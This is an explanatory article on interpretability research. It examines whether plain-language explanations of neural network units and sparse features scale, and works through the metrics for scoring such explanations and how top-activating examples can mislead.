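# Do human-readable explanations of neural network features scale?

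## Features and what counts as explaining one

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn tasks from examples, such as labeling photographs or continuing a text. A network consists of layers of simple units, each of which combines numbers from earlier layers and passes on a new number. The arithmetic at any one unit is easy to follow, but it does not explain why the network as a whole behaves as it does. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary of the AI company's research, starts from this problem, as does the wider field of interpretability. One common method in the field is to describe in plain words what each unit responds to, such as "dogs" or "legal language". Modern networks have thousands or millions of units, so the method's usefulness depends on how well it works across all of them.

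### One unit and its label

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is an image classifier that Google researchers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. One of its middle layers contains a unit called "mixed4a, unit 143". *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, shows an image that a computer adjusted until this unit responded strongly. The image contains eyes and edges that curve downward. A person who saw only this image would probably label the unit "tops of dog heads".

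If a unit is labelled "dog heads", it should activate on dog heads in photographs nobody has looked at yet, and not on beaches, cars or cutlery. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) defines this precisely: the unit should activate on all the inputs that fit the explanation, and only those. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, likewise treats an explanation as a classifier that sorts inputs into those that activate the unit and those that do not. Such a classifier can miss inputs that activate the unit, which lowers its recall (the share of activating inputs that fit the explanation), or include inputs that do not, which lowers its precision (the share of inputs fitting the explanation that activate the unit).

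The label "tops of dog heads" does not fit unit 143. When the computer generated several pictures at once, using a rule that rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes and one had edges curving upward. "Fur texture" was a better label. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported it, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit. The spoon counts against the recall of "tops of dog heads", as does any patch of fur without a head. A smooth-coated dog that did not activate the unit would count against the label's precision.

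A *unit* is any part of a network that gives one number per input, and that number is its *activation*. In language models the usual unit is a neuron, which Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define as one of the intermediate dimensions of a feed-forward layer. They count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive. Unit 143 is a channel in an image model. The network applies the same small computation at every position in the image, so a single photograph produces a grid of numbers, and researchers must decide how to turn the grid into one number. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) takes the average over all positions. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026), which deals with sequences, keeps the highest value, and *DUNE* (2026) treats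 each position as a separate input. A small dog in the corner of a large photograph has a high maximum and a low average, so the choice of method can determine which photographs reach the top of the list.

The *probing dataset* is the collection of inputs on which researchers record a unit's activations. An *exemplar* is a natural image from this dataset that strongly activates the unit. For unit 143, it might be a close-up of a shaggy dog. A *feature visualisation* is a synthetic image, like the one with the eyes and the curved edges. To make one, a computer starts with random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, adjusts the pixels to increase it, and repeats. Without constraints, this tends to produce high-frequency noise that strongly activates the unit but resembles nothing in real life. Researchers therefore penalise fine-grained noise, shift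 and rotate the image slightly between steps, or restrict the search to images that a second network rates as natural.

A dataset exemplar shows a whole scene without marking which part activated the unit. Everything in a feature visualisation is there because it raised the activation, but the method usually produces a single extreme case. Searching the dataset can also find images that activate the unit moderately or weakly.

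### From cat neurons to network units

The practice of explaining a visual system one cell at a time comes from neuroscience, and one of its early discoveries was accidental. In 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats, using spots of light and glass slides with a black dot on them. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, recalled that one cell did not respond for three or four hours, then fired like a machine gun as they inserted a slide. The cell was responding to the faint straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, rather than to the dot, and it responded only when the line fell within a narrow range of orientations.

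Hubel and Wiesel published early findings in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959), then classified a larger sample of 303 cells in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962). They called 233 of these cells simple. From a map of the regions where light raised or lowered a simple cell's firing, they could usually predict qualitatively how it would respond to any shape. They had studied 117 of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, and were less certain of the layout of those regions there. They called the other 70 cells complex. Maps made with small spots failed to predict these cells' responses to other shapes, and often no such map could be made. One cell did not respond to round spots of any size, and they discovered only by trying many shapes that it responded to a thin horizontal slit.

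An artificial network is easier to study than a cat's brain, because a researcher can record every unit on every image and compute exactly how a change to the image would change the activation. *Feature Visualization* credits Erhan and colleagues with the core idea of optimising an image for a unit, which they introduced in 2009, and lists refinements from 2015 and 2016, most of which suppress noise. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) then argued that single units deserve the kind of study that biologists give to cells. Their best example was a family of units in InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. They offered seven lines of evidence, several of which visual neuroscientists had long used. For instance, when a researcher rotates an image that activates one curve unit, that unit's activation fades and the activation of the next unit in the family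 rises.

Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the field was divided, with sceptics holding that networks rely mostly on texture and local structure and that units that seemed meaningful had often been misread. They thought part of the trouble was a lack of language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector that merely correlates with the object. Unit 143 is easy to misread in this way. Neuroscience and neural network research now borrow methods from each other. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses a language model to read captions of the 15 images that activate a monkey's visual neuron most and the 15 that activate it least, and to propose what distinguishes them.

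### Features, and why one unit can respond to several

A *feature* is a property of the input that a unit, or a direction in the network's internal state, represents. For example, fur texture is a feature that unit 143 of InceptionV1 represents.

A stricter definition is hard to find. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, so an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" qualifies as fully as either alone. The second requires that people understand the feature, which excludes anything AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein shapes, may have learned about chemistry that chemists don't yet understand. The third, which they preferred, defines features as the properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular.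 The choice matters for scaling because, under the second definition, every feature is explainable by definition and the only open question is how much of a network consists of features.

A layer of $n$ units produces $n$ numbers for each input, which together fix a point in an $n$-dimensional space with one axis per unit. A "direction in the internal state" is a direction in this space, which corresponds to a weighted combination of units. For example, *Feature Visualization* describes adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit to get a direction for black and white mosaics. A network's features need not lie along the axes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to Smolensky in 1986.

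A unit that responds to several unrelated things is *polysemantic*. Unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues checked that it was not detecting a subtle quality shared by cats and cars. Variety among the exemplars does not by itself show that a unit is polysemantic. Unit 143 responds to dogs and to a spoon, but one property, their texture, explains both responses.

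The leading explanation for polysemantic units is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a very small model with five features to store in two dimensions. When all the features were present in most inputs, the model kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the model stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

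Some arithmetic shows why rarity matters. Suppose the five directions have length one. Neighbours in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along either neighbouring direction gives cos 72°, about 0.31, although the neighbour is absent. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes the false signal but shrinks the true one to 0.69. Now suppose two features that are not neighbours are present. Their directions partly oppose each other, so each reads only 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62. After the subtraction, the model registers only that absent feature. Superposition therefore helps only if such combinations are rare. It also makes the two units hard to label, because several of the five features contribute to each. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries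 over from toy models to real networks.

If the features do lie along directions that cross many units, researchers can try to recover those directions with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). They train this second network to expand a model's internal state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and then reconstruct the original state from the list. Each position in the list is a *sparse feature*. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used this method to turn a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 sparse features. Each feature has one number per input, so people can try to explain it like any other unit, though it may not be easier to explain.

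### Inputs, effects and single decisions

From here on, an explanation is a short text or a set of example images meant to show a reader which inputs activate a unit. People also use the word for two other things.

One kind of explanation describes what a unit does to the network's output. Suppose a unit in a language model activates on the word "Eiffel" and makes "Tower" more likely to come next. "The word Eiffel" describes its inputs and "promotes Tower" describes its effect. Either description could be right while the other was wrong, and a unit with an accurate label for its inputs can have no effect on what the network does. Elhage and colleagues mention neurons whose evident role is to help produce certain words. EleutherAI estimates such effects by calculating which words a sparse feature promotes most. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests the two kinds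 of claim separately. One test compares the explanation with recorded activations, and the other intervenes on the neuron to see whether the network's behaviour changes as the explanation implies.

The other explains a single decision, such as which pixels of a particular photograph led a classifier to label it "dog". *Feature Visualization* calls this attribution, and *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) refers to local explanations for individual predictions. Such an explanation can be entirely correct for that photograph without showing what any unit would do with another.

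### Three senses of scaling

Saying that explanations scale may mean that researchers can produce them for more units. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* says that inspecting neurons by hand does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. GPT-2 XL, the fairly small language model whose neurons OpenAI tried to explain, has 307,200 of them. At five minutes each, one person would need more than twelve working years. SAEs can have millions of features, which prompted *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Neuronpedia is a public website for browsing units. By November 2026, its blog, *The Residual Stream*, had announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from the site's community.

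Scaling may also mean that an explanation holds for all of a unit's activations, including weak and moderate ones. People usually look at the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, which are often well under 1% of the dataset. *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up to *Zoom In*, instead sorts images by how strongly they activate the curve units and examines what the images at each level contain. At low activation levels, the images include edges and angles, which the article treats as a natural extension of curve detection. This analysis took a great deal of work for a single family of units.

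Scaling may also mean that the method keeps working as networks grow. A larger model could have cleaner units because it has more room for its features, or it could have features so specialised that no short phrase describes them. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* studies single neurons across models of different sizes for this reason.

Progress in one of these senses does not bring progress in the others. A program can label every unit in a network of any size by reading the twenty inputs that activate each unit most strongly and writing a phrase for that unit, but the phrases may still leave out most of what the units respond to.

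### The argument for scaling

The hope behind this research can be set out as an argument:

1. A short description can capture what a unit does on all inputs.
2. A machine can find that description.
3. A machine can check it.
4. People who read the description can predict what the unit will do.
5. So researchers can explain whole networks in this way.

The following sections test the four premises. The argument needs all of them, but they are separate claims. For example, a good description of a unit may exist even if no machine finds it. If the checking in premise 3 rewards something other than accuracy on all inputs, high scores will not support premise 1, however many units receive them. OpenAI's proposal relies on both premises 2 and 3 because the language model GPT-4 writes the explanations and also scores them, so a blind spot in GPT-4 could affect both an explanation and its test.

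Premise 4 is the oldest of the four, since Hubel and Wiesel already relied on it when they predicted a simple cell's responses from a map. It is also the easiest to overlook when machines both write and check the explanations. An accurate description of a polysemantic unit might run to forty clauses, with exceptions, and a scoring program would process it better than a person would. Shortening the description to "cats and cars" makes it readable but loses some of the accuracy that premise 1 requires.

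## Accuracy across a whole dataset

The argument's first premise is that a short description can capture what a unit does on all inputs. Testing this requires a metric for how well a description matches a unit. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared 18 such metrics, most of them from earlier studies, which often gave no reason for choosing them. Nearly all are functions of the same two lists of numbers, a common form they named NeuronEval. On most of the 18 metrics, a correct explanation scored almost the same as one that was much too broad or much too narrow.

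### Two lists of numbers

For a probing dataset of $N$ inputs, the *activation vector* $a$ lists the unit's activation on each input, so $a_i$ is its activation on input $i$. The *concept vector* $c$ lists how well the explanation fits each input, from 0 to 1. If two out of three raters say the seventh image shows a dog, then $c_7$ for the explanation "dog" is 0.67. Researchers can easily get $a$ by running the network. To get $c$, they have to pay raters, find a dataset that already has labels, use a model to estimate the labels, or generate new inputs to specification.

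Some metrics need yes-or-no values. Let $A_i = 1$ if the activation on input $i$ is above some cut-off, such as the top 1%, and 0 otherwise. Let $C_i = 1$ if $c_i$ is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i A_i C_i}{\sum_i A_i} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i A_i C_i}{\sum_i C_i}$$

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_i A_i C_i}{\sum_i A_i + \sum_i C_i - \sum_i A_i C_i}$$

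$$\text{correlation} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a \, \sigma_c}$$

The sum $\sum_i A_i C_i$ counts the inputs that both activate the unit and fit the explanation. Intersection over union (IoU) divides this count by the number of inputs that do either, so inputs that do only one lower the score. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so it always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU. The correlation score, which needs no cut-off, uses the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each list and reaches 1 when the two lists rise and fall in exact proportion.

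Some papers treat the explanation as the truth and the unit as the predictor, which swaps precision and recall. Studies also differ in where $c$ comes from, whether they score whole inputs or single words and pixels, and which dataset they use, so two scores with the same name may not be comparable.

### Raters who see only the strongest activations

Perhaps the most common check on an explanation is to show people the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the explanation fits them. The share that fit is $\sum_i A_i C_i / \sum_i A_i$, which is recall. The formula doesn't use the values of $c$ for any other images, so nobody has to collect them, but the check also can't penalize an explanation for fitting images outside the top group.

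Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary "pet" neuron and six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron activates on the first three.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is perfect for "animal", because all three activating images show animals. Precision is perfect for "dog" and "cat", because every image that fits them activates the neuron. Of these three measures, only IoU singles out "pet". The correlation score is 0.71 for "dog" and 1 for "pet", but it is undefined for "animal", because "animal" fits every image in the dataset and so doesn't vary.

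### A rare concept

The pet neuron activates on half of the six images, but most units activate on a much smaller share of inputs. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 images, of which 10,000 show animals, and 100 of those show dogs. A unit has activation 1 on the dog images and 0 on all the others, and someone proposes the explanation "animals" for it.

All 100 activating images show animals, so recall is 100/100 = 1. Of the 10,000 animal images only 100 activate the unit, so precision is 100/10,000 = 0.01. For lists of zeros and ones, the correlation formula simplifies to

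$$r = \frac{p_{ac} - p_a p_c}{\sqrt{p_a(1-p_a)\,p_c(1-p_c)}}$$

where $p_a$ is the share of images that activate the unit, $p_c$ the share that fit the explanation, and $p_{ac}$ the share that do both. Here $p_a$ and $p_{ac}$ are both 0.002 and $p_c$ is 0.2, which gives

$$r = \frac{0.002 - 0.0004}{\sqrt{0.002 \times 0.998 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}} = \frac{0.0016}{0.0179} \approx 0.09$$

The correct explanation, "dogs", would score 1.

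Filling in $c$ for 50,000 images is expensive, and researchers often use top-and-random sampling instead, as OpenAI did when it had a model predict activations from each explanation. Suppose they take the 25 images with the strongest activations and 25 random ones. The top 25 all show dogs. Of the random 25, a fifth show animals on average, which makes five, and most likely none shows a dog. So 25 of the 50 images activate the unit, 30 fit "animals", and 25 do both:

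$$r = \frac{0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}} = \frac{0.2}{0.245} \approx 0.82$$

Animals that don't activate the unit outnumber dogs by 99 to 1 in the full dataset, but dogs outnumber them by five to one in the sample.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives a more extreme case from text. A neuron activates only on "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". On a test set with equal numbers of both years, the explanation's precision is 0.5. But the usual score came from five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. If a share $p$ of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is $1-(1-p)^5$, or about $5p$ when $p$ is small. If one excerpt in 10,000 contains "2001", the mistake would show up in about one test in 2,000.

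Oversampling the strongest activations does not distort the result if each image is weighted by the number of images it represents. In the dog example, each of the 25 top images represents four dogs, and each random image represents about 2,000 of the other images. The estimated number of animals is then 25 × 4 + 5 × 1,996 = 10,080, and the correlation returns to about 0.09. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) apply this correction to human ratings in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. Rating every image in their dataset would have cost about $600 for one unit and one explanation. A purely random sample could miss rare concepts entirely, since 50 random images in the dog example would contain no dog about 90% of the time. They used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to estimate which images fit the explanation, and mostly showed raters images that activated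 the unit strongly and probably fitted. With the correction, this method needed about 30 times fewer ratings than random sampling for the same error, though raters' mistakes remain a problem for rare concepts.

The correction removes the bias but not the luck of the draw. If the explanation were "dogs and harps", and 100 of the images showed harps, then 25 random images would include no harp 95% of the time, and no weighting can restore an image that isn't there. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived how much data each metric needs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, an estimate of precision lies within

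$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of the true value, where $m$ counts only the sampled inputs that fit the explanation. To get within 0.1 with 95% confidence, $m$ has to be 185. If the explanation fits one input in 500, that takes a random sample of more than 90,000. Researchers who pick the best of 1,000 candidate explanations need $m$ to be about 530, because all 1,000 estimates have to be close at once. These are guarantees for the worst case, and smaller samples will often do.

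### Testing the metrics themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two checks for whether a metric reacts to a bad explanation. They work as follows:

1. Take a unit and the concept vector of its correct explanation, and compute the metric.
2. For the missing-labels test, change each 1 in the concept vector to 0 with probability one half. The result resembles an explanation that is too narrow.
3. For the extra-labels test, change randomly chosen zeros to ones until there are about twice as many ones. The result resembles an explanation that is too broad.
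4. Compute the metric again. On a scale from 0 to 1, it should have fallen by more than 0.001.
5. Repeat for many units and record the share for which the metric fell.

They ran the tests on real units in eight settings, including image classifiers, models trained on bird photographs and the language models GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. They also simulated units that match their explanation perfectly and activate on anything from half of the inputs to one in 10,000. A metric passed if, on average, it fell for more than 90% of units in each test, for both real and simulated units. The table gives the averages for real units.

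| Metric | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when labels were extra |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| Top-and-random correlation | 88% | 60% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |

Only the five metrics at the top passed. Cosine similarity is correlation computed without subtracting the means. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over all levels of recall, which rises as the standard for "fits the explanation" loosens.

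Recall fails because extra labels can never lower it. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that an explanation fits a random activating input better than a random non-activating one, with ties counting half. In the dog example, "animals" fits every dog, fails to fit 40,000 of the 49,900 other images, and ties on the other 9,900. Its AUC is (40,000 + 4,950)/49,900, or 0.90. An explanation that fits the 100 dogs and 100 unrelated images would have an AUC of 0.999, because the 100 mistakes are a small share of the 49,900 images that don't activate the unit. Top-and-random correlation fails because the random half of the sample rarely contains any of the extra inputs.

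The simulated units show that rarity is the cause. Extra labels lowered top-and-random correlation in 93% of runs when a unit activated on 10% of inputs, but in only 23% when it activated on 1% and 3% when it activated on 0.1%. The change in AUC fell below the threshold at an activation rate somewhere between 1% and 0.1%. Many sparse features activate even less often than that.

The same imbalance distorts accuracy, the share of inputs on which unit and explanation agree. An explanation that fits no image would agree with the dog unit on 49,900 of the 50,000 images, giving it an accuracy of 99.8%, while "animals" would score 80.2%. Accuracy needed the least data for a stable estimate in simulations by Yan and colleagues, so a metric that is easy to estimate can still be a poor test of an explanation.

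Most of the results stayed the same with thresholds ten times smaller and ten times larger than 0.001. The AUC of the overly broad explanation does fall slightly, but no threshold would detect this for every unit, because the change shrinks towards zero as the unit becomes rarer. By contrast, extra labels lower the F1 score of a perfect explanation from 1 to 2/3, however rare the unit is.

Another objection is that the errors in real explanations aren't random. Somebody who mislabels a poodle unit is more likely to write "dogs" than "poodles and some unrelated photographs". Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier, using real broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a hierarchical dictionary. With the broader category, AUC fell for 52% of units, compared with 17% when the extra labels were random. Top-and-random correlation fell for 70%, compared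 with 47%. Both were still well short of 90%, while the five passing metrics stayed above 91% on both tests. The random version somewhat overstates how badly some metrics fail, but the same metrics pass and fail in both versions.

Despite these results, AUC on top and random examples remains in use. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) included it among four common scores for explanations of sparse features. When they drew a different random set of activating examples, the ten features with the best AUC overlapped with the previous ten only about as much as expected by chance.

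### Units whose function is known

The last layer of an image classifier has one unit for each class, so the correct explanation of each unit is the name of its class. Oikarinen and colleagues used such units to compare the metrics. In ten settings, they used each metric to score every pairing of a unit with a candidate explanation. They then measured how consistently the correct pairs scored above the incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.

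In one of them, the candidates were the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Almost every metric did well, with recall, AUC and top-and-random correlation all above 0.99. The researchers then added 400 broader categories, with a unit for each.

| Metric | ImageNet with broader categories | Average of ten settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 0.88 | 0.84 |
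| F1 and IoU | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Precision | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Top-and-random correlation | 0.44 | 0.66 |

A weak metric can therefore look reliable as long as no candidate explanation is too general. This matters for explanations written by language models, which have no set limit on how general they can be. Precision does nearly as well as F1 in this comparison even though it failed the missing-labels test, which suggests that the settings gave few chances to choose an explanation that was too narrow.

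Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing the two tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable metric. For example, when they added 1 to every activation of the units in a bird classifier, cosine similarity's score on units of known function dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, while all other metrics stayed the same. This constant shift is unimportant for the network because the next layer can absorb it. Some failures also don't show in the averages. On the last layer of a place classifier, F1 and IoU fell for only 57% of units when half the labels were missing, whereas correlation fell for at least 97% of units in all eight settings.

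Nobody knows the true function of most units in hidden layers, so for these the researchers treated the class with the highest IoU as correct, which could favour IoU and F1. Units in the last layer have a known function because training gave them one, but they may not be typical. Both tests also start from true labels, so they don't measure errors in a concept vector that comes from raters or a model. Even a perfect score applies only to the probing dataset. OpenAI warned that explanations with high scores could do very poorly on texts unlike those in the test, because they describe a correlation and not the mechanism behind it.

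### Inputs made to fit the explanation

Precision is hard to estimate when few inputs in the dataset fit the explanation, so some methods generate inputs that do. *CoSy* (2024) gives the explanation to an image generator and compares the unit's activations on the resulting images with its activations on ordinary photographs. The score is the probability that a generated image activates the unit more than a photograph does, which is an AUC with the roles reversed. For sparse features in language models, *SAGE* (2025) and *SAEExplainer* (2026) have a language model write sentences from the explanation and report the share that activate the feature above half its recorded maximum.

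Such scores favour explanations that are too narrow. If the dog unit were explained as "poodles", the generated images would all show poodles and activate the unit, so the score would be perfect even though no other dogs were tested. Oikarinen and colleagues trace the problem to the concept vector, which is 1 for the generated images and 0 for all the photographs, although some photographs may show dogs. Under IoU or correlation, those photographs would count against even the correct explanation. The reversed AUC hardly changes when labels are missing, so it avoids this penalty, but for the same reason it hardly changes when the explanation is too narrow.

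Generated inputs can also make an overly broad explanation look accurate. EleutherAI discusses a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and warns that a model writing test sentences may cover only some of the relevant contexts. If the model's sentences for "the word stop" nearly all contained "don't stop", the explanation would seem precise because the test would include no sentences about, for example, a bus stop, where the feature doesn't activate.

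Generated inputs are better used to measure precision alone. For each explanation, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* has GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each into a sentence. Precision is the share of these sentences that activate the neuron. For recall, the paper searches a large corpus for text that activates the neuron and has GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fits the explanation. An F1 score combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low. *SAGE* pairs its score on generated sentences with the correlation between predicted and actual activations on other texts, taken from groups with high, medium and low activation.

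When a sentence that fits the explanation fails to activate a feature, the problem may be the feature rather than the explanation's wording. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using explanations. They had GPT-4.1-mini write ten texts similar to ones that activated a feature, then counted how many of the new texts activated it. They studied 2,061 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. Of the 1,347 whose explanations had high automated scores, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. No wording could be precise for such a feature, because it activates on only some of a set of texts that people can't tell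 apart. These features were a small minority, but the researchers had already excluded almost 80% of the features they sampled, partly because some were too rare and others failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples.

### Choosing a metric for a purpose

Oikarinen and colleagues say the failure of AUC fits a common view in statistics that AUC is a poor choice when positive cases are rare and that AUPRC is better. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that this view is wrong as a general rule. The two metrics differ mainly in how they weight false positives. AUC weights all false positives equally, while AUPRC divides the false positive rate by the share of inputs that score at least as high. In the dog example, "animals" wrongly covers 9,900 of the 49,900 non-activating images, or 19.8%. Dividing by the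 20% of images that show animals gives 0.99, which leaves an AUPRC of about 0.01.

The right weighting depends on what people want from the explanation. A reader who expects the unit to activate whenever an animal appears will be wrong 99 times out of 100, and an AUPRC of 0.01 reflects that. For someone who wants to rule out images that can't activate the unit, an AUC of 0.90 is reasonable, because "animals" rules out 40,000 such images without excluding any dogs. People usually read an explanation to learn what the unit responds to, which is closer to the first use.

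IoU and F1 have a different weakness in that they depend on the cut-off for a strong activation. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) describes a unit in a place classifier for which "ocean" had an IoU of 0, although ocean scenes were among the nine images that activated it most. The paper uses this example to argue for AUC. The example is a good reason to avoid a cut-off, but not to choose AUC over correlation, which doesn't need one either.

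Correlation performs best in both sets of tests, but it combines two kinds of error into one number. For the dog unit, an explanation that fits only half of the dogs has a correlation of 0.71, and so does one that fits all the dogs and 100 other images. Looking at recall and precision separately shows whether an explanation leaves something out.

Correlation also gives most weight to the strongest activations, even when it is computed over the whole dataset. Suppose the dog unit has activation 10 on 20 huskies and activation 1 on the 80 other dogs. As yes-or-no explanations, "huskies" then has a correlation of 0.98 and "dogs" only 0.61, although huskies make up just a fifth of the images that activate the unit. An explanation that predicted ten times as much activation for huskies as for other dogs, and none for other images, would have a correlation of 1.

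## What the strongest responses leave out

Explaining a unit from its strongest activations alone would work if its weaker activations were fainter responses to the same thing. This is nearly true of the curve units in InceptionV1, but *Curve Detectors* raised the possibility that a unit could behave completely differently at weaker activations. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) then reported that some units in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, abruptly change behaviour between medium and strong activations.

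### Removing units one at a time

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect on a network comes from the images that activate it most. They used ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, and repeated these steps for every unit:

1. Run the network on 50,000 photographs. For each one, note whether the network predicts the correct class, and record the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability.
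2. Set the unit's activation to zero on every photograph and run the network again.
3. Compute the unit's impact on each photograph from the changes in correctness and loss.
4. Sort the photographs by the unit's original activation, averaged over all positions, and find what share of the total impact comes from the top of the list.

Let $C(x)$ be 1 if the network classifies photograph $x$ correctly and 0 if not, and let $L(x)$ be the loss. With $C_0$ and $L_0$ for the same quantities after the unit's removal, the impact is

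$$I(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{C(x) - C_0(x)}{\sum_{x'} C(x')} + \frac{L_0(x) - L(x)}{\sum_{x'} L(x')}\right)$$

A positive value means that the unit helped. *Top Impact* is the share of all impact, ignoring signs, that comes from the fraction $\beta$ of photographs with the strongest activations:

$$TI(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{top } \beta} |I(x)|}{\sum_{x} |I(x)|}$$

If every photograph mattered equally, $TI(\beta)$ would equal $\beta$. The table gives averages over units.

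| Photographs with the strongest activations | First layer | Last block of layers | All units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (100) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 2% (1,000) | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 10% (5,000) | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 50% (25,000) | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

A photograph in the top 0.2% matters seven to eight times as much as an average one, but the top 0.2% is only 100 photographs, which together carry 1.5% of the unit's effect. Some automatic methods generate their labels from those 100, and others from only the top 15, which carry 0.26%. In the first layer, the effect is spread almost evenly across photographs. Part of the reason may be that early units respond to small patches, and averaging over the whole photograph hides a strong response in one corner.

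These figures probably exaggerate the importance of weak activations. Top Impact ignores signs, so a photograph counts as much when removing the unit improves the prediction as when it worsens it, and thousands of tiny changes in both directions add up. Setting an activation to zero also removes any constant part of the unit's output. Suppose a unit has activation 5 on 100 photographs of dogs and 0.5 on the other 49,900, and the effect of an intervention is proportional to how far it moves the activation. Zeroing the unit moves its activation by a total of 500 on the dogs and 24,950 on everything else, so the dogs account for 2% of the effect, the same as the average in the last block. Yet the unit only distinguishes dogs from everything else, and a fixed number added in the next layer could replace its constant 0.5. If the researcher replaces each activation with the unit's average, 0.509,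 instead of zero, the dogs account for half of the effect.

A unit's strongest activations can therefore have a low Top Impact even if there is nothing else about the unit to explain. To find out whether the weaker activations have content of their own, researchers have to look at the inputs that cause them.

### What moderate activations contain

Oikarinen and Weng divided the range between zero and a unit's maximum activation into eight equal intervals, then charted the ImageNet classes of the photographs in each interval. Neuron 136, in the last block of ResNet-50, responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Neuron 140 responds mostly to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds of bird at different levels. Someone who saw only the top photographs for neuron 136 would label it "snow" and would not expect it to activate on dogs. The chart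 relies on ImageNet's labels, which name one object per photograph, so it does not by itself rule out that some of the dogs were standing in snow.

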